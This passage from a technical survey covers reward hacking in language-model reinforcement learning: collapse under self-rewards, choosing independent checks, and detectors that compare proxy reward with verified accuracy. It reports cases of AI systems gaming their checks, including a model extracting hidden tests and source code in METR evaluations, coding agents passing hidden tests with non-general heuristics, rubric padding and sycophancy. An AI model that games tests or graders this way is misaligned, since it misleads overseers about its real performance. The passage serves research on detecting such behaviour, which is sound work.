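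Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through DAPO. Rewarding the product of token probabilities led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003.

The two entropy-based rewards, token-level entropy and the average log-probability, led to repetition instead. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens of real reasoning at a probability of 0.7 each, for an average log-probability of −0.36. If it then repeats a stock phrase for 150 tokens at 0.99 each, the average rises to −0.10. The repetition raises this reward, but it would lower a reward based on the product of the probabilities. Self-certainty also averages over tokens but did not fail in this way, so a reward's formula only roughly predicts how answer length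 will drift. Anyone monitoring a run with a confidence-based reward should track length and repetition as well as accuracy.

The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of solutions per question. Mini-batch size and the number of solutions greatly affected when performance declined, but it eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even a run that combined the most stable choices collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

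Self-judging did better in the same paper, though on a narrower test. Two Qwen3 base models trained on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and judged their own solutions. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. Their agreement with the truth then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true reward kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. An instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

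The paper classes this as an external reward, on the grounds that checking is easier than solving. That seems generous, because the reward was the model's own verdict, whereas a calculator would check the arithmetic equally well however the model changed. The self-judging model in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* also improved at first, and its accuracy fell only when researchers trained it far past the plateau. If a run stops while accuracy is still rising, we can't rule out that accuracy would have fallen with more training.

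### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each, and found that more data made training less safe. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

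Shafayat and colleagues saw similar stability when they trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model came to give the same answer every time on nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. They explain that when all 32 solutions to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so none is better than the group's average and the update has nothing to reinforce. With thousands of problems, there are always some on which the model's answers still differ.

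Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a mathematical account of the effect. His model has N questions with two possible answers each, + and −. Some parameters affect only one question, while a shared parameter shifts every question towards the same answer, much as a general fondness for answering "1" would. If z_i is the log-odds of + on question i, then on average

rate of change of z_i = (η/N) F(z_i) + η λ² ⟨F⟩.

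Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of the shared parameter and F is the average push that voting gives to a single question. The angle brackets denote an average over all questions. With three samples per question, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +.

The first term sharpens each question separately and weakens as N grows, because each question comes up less often. The second doesn't weaken, because every question contributes to it. If half the questions lean towards + and half lean equally towards −, their contributions cancel. The outcome then depends on how the questions respond to a small accidental tilt.

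Suppose the model gives each question's preferred answer 60% of the time, and chance then shifts all the questions slightly towards +. The questions that lean + move to 62% and push towards + with a force of 0.057. Those that lean − drop to 58% and push towards − with a force of only 0.039, so the tilt towards + grows. If the questions start at 90% instead, a shift to 91% and 89% produces forces of 0.067 towards + and 0.076 towards −, and the tilt shrinks. The switch from growing to shrinking happens at about 79%, where F reaches its maximum of 0.096.

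Collapse is thus a race. The tilt grows while questions are undecided, and individual sharpening gradually makes them too confident to tip over. More questions slow the sharpening and give the tilt more time. The critical number of questions is approximately

N_c ≈ 2.6 / ( λ² ln( 0.096 / F₀ ) ),

where F₀ is the initial push on a question and 2.6 is a constant that Ding fitted to simulations. With λ = 0.1, questions that start at 60% would collapse once there are more than about 370 of them. Starting at 70% raises the threshold to about 1,900. Above 79%, the theory predicts no collapse with any number of questions. In simulations above the threshold, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of chance.

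Ding also tested the mechanism in a small neural network that compared the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. A version built to cancel any shift common to all inputs never collapsed. When he restored a shared bias, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run failed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse. It doesn't show that the same mechanism produced the constant answer 1 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because Ding didn't test a pretrained language model and nobody has measured λ in one.

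### Why wrong votes can still give useful gradients

Shared parameters also help explain why self-rewarded training works before it fails. For each question in a batch, the training program computes a gradient, the direction to move the parameters to raise the reward on that question. It then adds the gradients and makes one update. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect even on its own question, and the gradients from the other questions can outweigh it.

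The effect of wrong votes depends mainly on whether their errors point the same way. Suppose the gradients from 256 questions each have a component of 0.15 in a common direction and a component of about 1 in a random direction. The common components add up to 38, while the random ones largely cancel and total about 16. Doubling the batch doubles the common total but multiplies the random total by only 1.4.

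In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, gradients computed from true answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.022 on questions where the majority vote was right. The errors introduced by voting had a similarity of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first training batch, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, by a first-order estimate.

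A second test, on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, deliberately changed the true labels. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards left the average direction of the update essentially unchanged. Flipping 20% by a rule based on response length reduced the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction to 0.29. Flipping 31% by that rule reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Majority voting mislabelled 7.5% of the same responses, and its update had a cosine similarity of 0.997. A 20% error rate can therefore be harmless or very damaging, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern.

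Training on votes also corrected some answers on problems outside the training set. The majority answer was wrong at the start on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that accuracy on two other competition sets improved even when the model was trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong.

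Gains like these don't prove that the votes carried useful information about correctness. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* acknowledges that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, and its only training runs used a Qwen model. The results also stop at step 20, after about 5,100 questions (256 per step). Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked later, after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. By step 20, training with true answers had already raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training with majority voting.

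Voting errors from different steps also pointed slightly in the same direction. Their average cosine similarity was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gradients from true answers. In Ding's theory, a tilt needs a slight common direction to grow. The two papers may be describing the same effect, with errors that cancel early in a run and later build up into a bias towards one answer. This is still speculation, because neither paper measures a language model's gradients as it collapses.

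### Whether collapse is inevitable

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* concludes that rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence lead to "inevitable collapse" when pushed beyond what the model knows. This claim is stronger than the paper's theorem, which shows only that the model's answer to each question converges to its initial majority answer. The theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes, which rules out a collapse in which the model learns to answer every question with 1. The claim of inevitability therefore depends on the experiments, but the paper's runs on small datasets did not collapse within 600 steps.

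Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in three passes over a larger dataset, the easiest third of DAPO (nearly 6,000 problems). This held whether they chose the problems by the model's true success rate or by how strongly its answers agreed with each other. The self-reward soon settled at around 0.9, leaving little to gain from further agreement. They caution that collapse could still happen with more training.

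Initial confidence seems to lower the risk of collapse without removing it. Ding reports that confident initial models never collapse, but this result applies to a model in which λ stays fixed. In his simulations, no question changed its answer when all of them started above the 79% threshold, even with ten times the usual training. The result didn't carry over to his small neural network. One version started with almost no undecided questions, so the theory predicted that it would be safe, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. More generally, predictions based on the initial network ranked the runs well by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse.

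In Ding's theory, "never collapse" means that a confident model keeps a different answer for each question, including all the answers that were wrong to begin with. The model avoids the fall in accuracy, but it doesn't learn to correct its mistakes.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, show that developers can prevent one form of collapse by changing the objective. They study a single question whose samples converge on one answer, and add a term that pulls the policy back towards giving all answers equally often. With ten possible answers and a reward equal to the probability that another sample agrees, the outcome depends on the term's coefficient:

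- Below 0.1, the policy always concentrates on one answer, almost always the one that was most likely at the start.
- Above about 0.28, it always returns to an even spread.
- In between, the result depends on where it started.

On MATH-500, a related bonus for rare answers kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model's samples from converging and raised the share of problems for which at least one of 32 samples was right. But it lowered the accuracy of single samples compared with ordinary majority voting. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability, so it can keep a right answer among the samples but cannot make it overtake a more probable wrong one.

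Calling collapse "inevitable" is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is still sensible to assume collapse in a long run on thousands of difficult questions, if the reward is based on votes or confidence and nothing counteracts the collapse. Most of the runs that avoided it used few or easy questions, a modified objective or fixed labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports an exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked reasoning, stayed stable under ordinary majority voting on the full DAPO set. All these runs ended after a limited number of steps, so they don't rule out a later collapse.

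### Using the time to collapse as a measurement

Models differ widely in how long they can train on their own rewards before failing. With majority voting on DAPO, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. For the related DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, more than 80% of self-assigned rewards were correct throughout. Rahman and colleagues also found that Qwen models generalised from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong, while Llama models did not.

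*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* defines a measure called the *Model Collapse Step*. Developers train a model on its own majority votes, with settings chosen to make it fail quickly. They record the first step at which *reward accuracy*, the agreement between the model's rewards and the true ones, drops below 1%. A later collapse suggests that the model is a better starting point for ordinary training with true answers.

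The researchers tried this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from training with true answers. The number of steps before collapse predicted these gains at least as well as the usual method of sampling many answers before training. Measuring it used 1.19 billion tokens across the seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs. Seven models is a small sample, and differences between families could account for part of the correlation.

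The paper says that the Model Collapse Step needs no true labels, but its definition uses reward accuracy, which compares the model's rewards with the true ones. The measure saves computation, but a team that doesn't have the right answers could not calculate it as defined.

The test also predicts poorly when a particular run will fail. Changing the mini-batch size or the number of solutions left the ranking of the models fairly stable but shifted the collapse by 50 steps or more for the stronger models. A model that lasts 195 steps under the harsh test settings might last much longer in an ordinary run, and the test can't be used to work out how much longer.

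## Choosing a verified outcome to check the reward against

Checking a run starts with deciding what counts as success when the reward cannot be trusted. The usual choices are problems with known answers, hidden tests, a second judge or reward model, and people who read a sample of the outputs. All four are sometimes wrong, and if a check has the same errors as the reward, its score will rise with the reward as the model exploits them.

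### Four kinds of check

| Check | Cost | Independence from the reward | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out labelled problems | Answer key costs money once; cheap to rerun | High if the key came from outside the model | Leaked problems, wrong keys, right answers in an unexpected format |
| Hidden tests | Slow to write; usually cheap to run | High if the model cannot reach them and they cover different behaviour from the visible tests | Thin coverage; an agent that finds the tests |
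| Second judge or reward model | Moderate, at every checkpoint | Low if it shares data, criteria or habits with the proxy | Shared errors; empty or merely plausible answers |
| Human audit | High and slow | High, unless the reward came from similar people's preferences | Mistakes that nobody looks up; disagreement between reviewers |

With labelled problems, "correct" means only that a program matched the model's answer to the key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are right. But the same checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general-science questions. A steady error rate would distort a trend very little, but the trend becomes misleading when training changes how the model writes its answers. If a model solves 70% of problems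 throughout, a drop in the checker's recognition rate from 93% to 86% lowers measured accuracy from 65% to 60%. A model can also score higher just by learning to put its answer in the box that the checker reads.

Test problems that leaked into a model's training data can make a useless reward look good. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of each problem's text, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. In another, random rewards raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards based on true answers raised it by 29.1. Researchers still disagree about whether leakage explains this, but a rise on that benchmark is poor evidence that a reward works. Problems written after the model's training data was collected are safer.

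Hidden tests suit programming tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) let coding agents see one set of tests and scored them on another. Across 30 systems-programming tasks, high scores on the visible tests could substantially overstate how well a program met its specification, especially on longer tasks. But *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, describes three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a heuristic that did not solve the general problem. The hidden tests didn't catch these heuristics because the test cases were badly distributed.

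A second judge can score essays or medical advice, which have no answer key, but it may be easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B wrongly approved, on average, 80.6% of responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase.

People can notice faults that nobody planned to measure. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that validated nearly anything users told it, then withdrew it three days later. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The users' preference was weak evidence because the reward included users' thumbs-up ratings.

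### Three rules

1. Never train on the check.
2. Keep its errors unlike the proxy's.
3. Draw it from the tasks that the run trains on.

The first rule applies to choosing between models as well as updating them. Suppose a team has 20 equally good checkpoints and picks the one with the best test score. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the winner will look, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. This is the regressional effect again, with the test as the proxy. The team can get a fair score for the winner from a second set of problems that nobody looks at until the choice is made.

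The third rule matters because a general benchmark can miss damage on the trained tasks. The simplest way to follow it is to set aside some problems from the training pool before the run and remove near-copies of them from the rest. Recording the result for every problem, not just the average, also helps. In one study of self-rewarded training that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while single-answer accuracy stayed flat or rose.

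### When the check shares the proxy's errors

The second rule is the hardest to follow. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic made an early attempt in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model (their term for a reward model) on each half. They then optimised policies of 13 million to 52 billion parameters against the "train" model and used the "test" model only for scoring. In every case the two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the test model's score fell below the train model's. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

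The split can reveal only errors that differ between the halves, such as those caused by which comparisons happened to end up in each. Bai and colleagues warned that their two preference models might fail in the same ways. Their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Both models could therefore learn to reward invented links, and both scores would then rise as the policy invented more of them.

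An error shared by the train and test models can hide much of the gap between the reward and the goal. Suppose the train score is G + B + Z₁ and the test score is G + B + Z₂, where G is the goal, B is the shared error, and Z₁ and Z₂ are each model's own errors. Suppose also that all four are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. An answer that scores 3 above average on the train model is, on average, 1 above average on each of G, B and Z₁, so its test score is 2 above average. The apparent reward gap (train minus test) is therefore 1, but the true gap (train minus goal) is 2, because subtracting the test score from the train score cancels B, however large it is.

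Bai and colleagues considered it more rigorous, though slow and expensive, to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy. The comparisons showed that the policies improved, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the preference models' predictions. This check was also limited because the raters were the same sort of people who had liked the broken links.

Using different models as judges may not reveal reward hacking if they share the training judge's rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with one model grading each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, kept separate from training, scored the answers with the same rubric. The panel exposed mistakes by a weak training judge. In the medical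 run with a stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, so an answer could gain from extra material and lose little for being wrong.

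Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure this with an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and so carried about as much independent information as 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4.

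*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, however, changing provider made almost no difference to how correlated the errors were. The errors of a frontier judge and a weaker open-weight judge were less correlated, at only 0.07 on average. But a panel that mixed the two kinds was no more accurate, with a majority vote that was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. For monitoring, the most important correlation is between the check's errors and the proxy's, which a team can estimate from a few hundred outputs with trusted labels.

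### How the scoring rule can decide the result

Even with good tasks, evaluators have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it used software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

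| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Dropping the runs left no data for several informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice.

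The rule for counting cheating runs can change the direction of a trend. Suppose that early in training a model honestly completes 60 tasks out of 100 and fails 40. Later it completes 50 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate has fallen from 60% to 50% if cheating counts as failure, but risen to 62.5% if the team drops the cheating runs and to 70% if cheating counts as success.

Counting cheating as failure seems the right rule for detecting reward hacking, as long as the team sets the rule before the run and reports the cheating rate alongside the score. The rule may understate what the model could do without cheating, and undetected cheating still counts as success.

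### How many items a check needs

A score based on a limited number of items is uncertain even when every label is right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At 70% accuracy on 500 items, the standard error is 2.05 percentage points. If a team draws a new sample of 500 at the next checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.9 points. A 3-point fall is then about one standard error, and a fall at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model had not changed.

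For a 3-point fall to equal two standard errors, the standard error of the difference must be 1.5 points:

n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.015² ≈ 1,870 items per checkpoint.

Even if accuracy really has fallen by 3 points, the measured fall will be less than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the fall 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level requires about 3,660 items per checkpoint, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

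Testing the same items at both checkpoints reduces the number needed, because an item that is hard at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next. Most results therefore stay the same and cancel out of the comparison. Suppose the number of correct answers on 500 fixed items falls from 350 to 335, a drop of 3 percentage points. If 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, and the drop is about 2.6 standard errors. If 60 went from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the same drop is only 1.5 standard errors. Both cases have the same two averages, which is another reason to keep the result for every item.

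A comparison of two different models with one answer per item should be closer to the second case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. By that rule, about 930 fixed items would measure the difference as precisely as 1,870 fresh ones. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are more alike than two separate models, so even fewer fixed items may be enough.

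Much of the remaining noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging reduces it. Wang compared two training runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. However, averaging over checkpoints makes it harder for a monitor to tell when a decline began. Sampling several answers per problem at a single checkpoint avoids this but takes more computation. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance of a score, and further answers can reduce it by at most two-thirds in total.

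Five hundred problems with 16 answers each are still 500 problems, and treating the answers as 8,000 independent results would make the standard error far too small. The same applies to translations of one question or several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Votes from several judges on the same pair of answers are not independent either. In one comparison by Hossain and colleagues, 1,000 votes from ten judges on 100 pairs showed a difference of 2.03 standard errors when every vote counted as independent, but 1.52 when each pair counted once.

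If 70% of outputs are correct, a human audit of 50 has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to detect a 3-point fall in accuracy. Reviewers' time is probably better spent measuring the automatic checker's errors, by reading some answers it accepted and some it rejected. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring these error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a checker correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

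## Detecting that proxy reward rises while verified results fall

Once a team has a verified outcome that it trusts, it can compare that score with the proxy reward at every checkpoint. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the warning sign as a pair of inequalities:

Ĵ(π_t+1) > Ĵ(π_t) and J(π_t+1) < J(π_t).

Here π_t is the policy at checkpoint t, Ĵ is its average proxy reward and J is its average score on the real task.

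Wahi notes that this does not cover every case of reward hacking. In one production system, revised instructions copied an AI judge's preferred wording, which raised the judge's pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision at identifying defects did not change, so the second inequality never held. The inequalities also count any difference, however small, as a rise or a fall, so they are unusable on raw scores.

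### Building the detector

The two scores often use different units. For example, a reward model may give values from −3 to 5, while accuracy runs from 0% to 100%. The reward gap between them then means little, because rescaling the proxy or adding a constant to it changes the gap. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, avoided this problem by having two judges grade the same answers against the same rubric. Where that isn't possible, a team can divide each score by its standard deviation across the reference policy's outputs. Wahi also suggests subtracting the gap at the start of the run to isolate what training added. Only the gap needs a common scale, because a drop in either score is visible in its original units. Reports should still show the two scores separately.

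Evaluations should run at fixed intervals on the same prompts. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to questions outside the training set. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much, so it could not supply the reward.

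Evaluating less often saves money but may leave too few evaluations to reveal a decline. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator of a shared training cluster, using a rule that stopped a run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. The simulated scores peaked 55% to 75% of the way through a run, so the 30% interval left hardly any later evaluations that could show two falls.

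Because scores fluctuate, teams usually smooth them. Yang and colleagues plotted the average of three successive evaluations. Teams can also fit a straight line to a rolling window and use its slope, as *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) does for logged rewards. Both methods delay the alarm. A three-point average lags by about one evaluation, and longer windows lag by more.

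The last step is to compare successive values and require the pattern to persist. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated workload, 60% of the runs that used human-preference rewards peaked and then declined, while the other 40% kept improving. Stopping a run after two consecutive falls caught 99.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of all the runs this rule stopped, 98.3% were declining. Stopping a run when its training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. Requiring four or more consecutive falls made the detector nearly useless, because it stopped at most two of 200 runs.

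These figures are better than many real runs would give, because every healthy run in the simulation improved until the end. Real runs often level off, and noise alone can then make the measured score fall. If the true score is constant and the noise is independent, three scores in a row are in strictly falling order one time in six. Over ten evaluations, the chance of at least two consecutive falls is 77%, and the chance of at least three is 23%.

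Smoothing the curve first makes false alarms from a persistence rule more likely. With three-point averages, each change is one third of the difference between the newest evaluation and the one three places before it. Two successive changes share no evaluation, so on a flat curve each is equally likely to be a rise or a fall, and both are falls one time in four. Smoothing does cut the typical size of these noisy changes to a third. A persistence rule should therefore also require falls of a minimum size, such as two standard errors of the paired difference between checkpoints.

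### Gap, slope and correlation

A team can base its alarm on the size of the reward gap, the slopes of the two curves, or the correlation between them. The invented run below shows how these differ. Both scores start at 60. The proxy reward rises by 3 points at every evaluation, while verified accuracy rises by 2 points at each evaluation up to the fifth and then falls by 1 point at each one after that. The slopes and correlation use the last five evaluations.

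| Evaluation | Proxy reward | Verified accuracy | Reward gap | Slope of accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 | 68 | 4 | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 75 | 67 | 8 | +1.4 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 78 | 66 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 81 | 65 | 16 | −0.4 | −0.55 |
| 9 | 84 | 64 | 20 | −1.0 | −1.00 |

An alarm set at a gap of 10 points sounds at evaluation 7. The slope and the correlation do not turn negative until evaluation 8, three evaluations after the peak, because their window still contains some of the earlier improvement.

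The gap alarm is faster here, but it would also have gone off in a healthy run. If accuracy had kept rising by 2 points per evaluation, the gap would have reached 10 at evaluation 11. Yang and colleagues' largest medical run had the same problem. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the proxy climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. A 25-point threshold would have triggered the alarm while the answers were still improving.

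A larger gap also does not mean more damage. Between steps 400 and 600, the medical run had an average gap of 40.3 points, and its gold score was 3.0 points below its peak. The matching science run had a smaller gap, 37.2 points, but its gold score was 17.1 points below its peak.

Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap and check whether the gold score falls while the proxy score rises. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can produce a gap of any size, but not this pattern. A gold judge whose errors change with the policy could produce it. Yang and colleagues think this is unlikely in their runs because late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied structural criteria without adding much content. However, they ran all but one of their configurations only once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking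 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use the gap but count it only when a known shortcut is also common among high-scoring outputs.

Opposite-signed slopes are the most direct evidence of harm, but they miss some cases. With a self-defined objective such as majority voting, the reward may reach its maximum before accuracy falls, so the proxy's slope is zero during the decline. A rule that flags falling accuracy whenever the proxy is not also falling would still catch this form of proxy collapse.

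The other is a plateau, in which the proxy rises and quality stays flat. Mahmoud and colleagues found this with their weak training judge and used a more sensitive measure. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated what share the whole panel of stronger judges rejected. In the medical run, that share grew from 39% to 65%, and it rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The share can grow partly because the model runs out of real improvements to make, which is also useful to know. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the weak-judge run peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not reveal this decline, since it peaked at or near the final checkpoint in all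 four main runs.

The evidence for windowed correlation is less convincing for language models. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) calculated the correlation between proxy and true rewards over windows of 50 time steps. Their detector raised an alarm when the correlation fell more than 0.5 below the level they expected from early training. Against expert labels, it had a precision of 0.789 and a recall of 0.834. They tested it on Atari games, simulated robots and similar environments, where both rewards are available at every time step. With one evaluation every 20 training steps, a 50-point window would take 1,000 steps to fill, longer than most of Yang and colleagues' runs.

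Shorter windows create a different problem, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of a change. If the expected correlation is 1 and accuracy levels off, noise alone will bring the five-evaluation correlation below 0.5 about 80% of the time. Correlation also doesn't reveal a widening gap while both scores rise. In the invented run, it is 1.00 at evaluation 5, and it would have been the same if accuracy had risen by only a tenth of a point each time.

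None of these statistics can reveal reward hacking if the policy also exploits errors in the check used to verify results. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that the gold judge also overrated. These outputs reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

### What the directions suggest about the cause

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, sorts changes between checkpoints by the direction in which the proxy reward and an outside judge's score each move. Different categories require different repairs.

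| Pattern | Proxy reward | Judge's score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Up | Up | Real improvement, unless the judge shares the proxy's errors |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | The policy is exploiting the proxy |
| Optimisation collapse | Down | Down | The training process is damaging the model, perhaps through updates that are too large |
| Proxy under-alignment | Down | Up | The proxy penalises something that the judge values |
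| Conservative stagnation | Flat | Flat | The policy is hardly changing, perhaps because the KL penalty is strong |
| Evaluator gaming | Any | Two judges move in opposite directions | Progress depends on which judge is asked |

Evaluator gaming is a separate flag, so a change can have both this flag and one of the other labels. The name is too strong, since two judges may disagree even when the policy has gamed neither. The remaining changes, in which only one of the two scores moved, are labeled "mixed or ambiguous". They include cases where the proxy rises and the judge's score stays the same, so the table's definition of reward hacking excludes plateaus in the judge's score.

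One of Abahana's examples is a request for advice on tax software. At step 1,000, the model named H&R Block and TurboTax. At step 1,200, it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the two judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

### Averages and individual prompts

The study applied this scheme to stored outputs from policies about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The data consisted of 61 rows of checkpoint averages and 1,920 prompt-level transitions, each comparing the model's responses to one of 64 prompts at two successive checkpoints. A Claude model and an OpenAI model rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. Most of the policies were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The "aggressive" PPO runs had no KL penalty.

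| Training method | KL coefficient | Prompt-level transitions | Share classed as reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive PPO | 0 | 256 | 14.5% |
| Uncertainty-penalised PPO, weight 0.1 | 0 | 256 | 11.3% |
| Uncertainty-penalised PPO, weight 0.5 | 0 | 256 | 10.9% |
| "Sampled" PPO | 0.001 | 256 | 7.4% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 128 | 0.8% |
| PPO | 0.01 | 128 | 0.8% |
| PPO | 0.03 | 128 | 9.4% |

Aggressive PPO had the highest share, 14.45%, but the shares did not fall steadily as the KL coefficient rose. The largest coefficient produced 12 cases, compared with one each at 0.005 and 0.01. The study did not repeat its runs with different random seeds, so the differences may be due more to variation between runs than to the coefficient.

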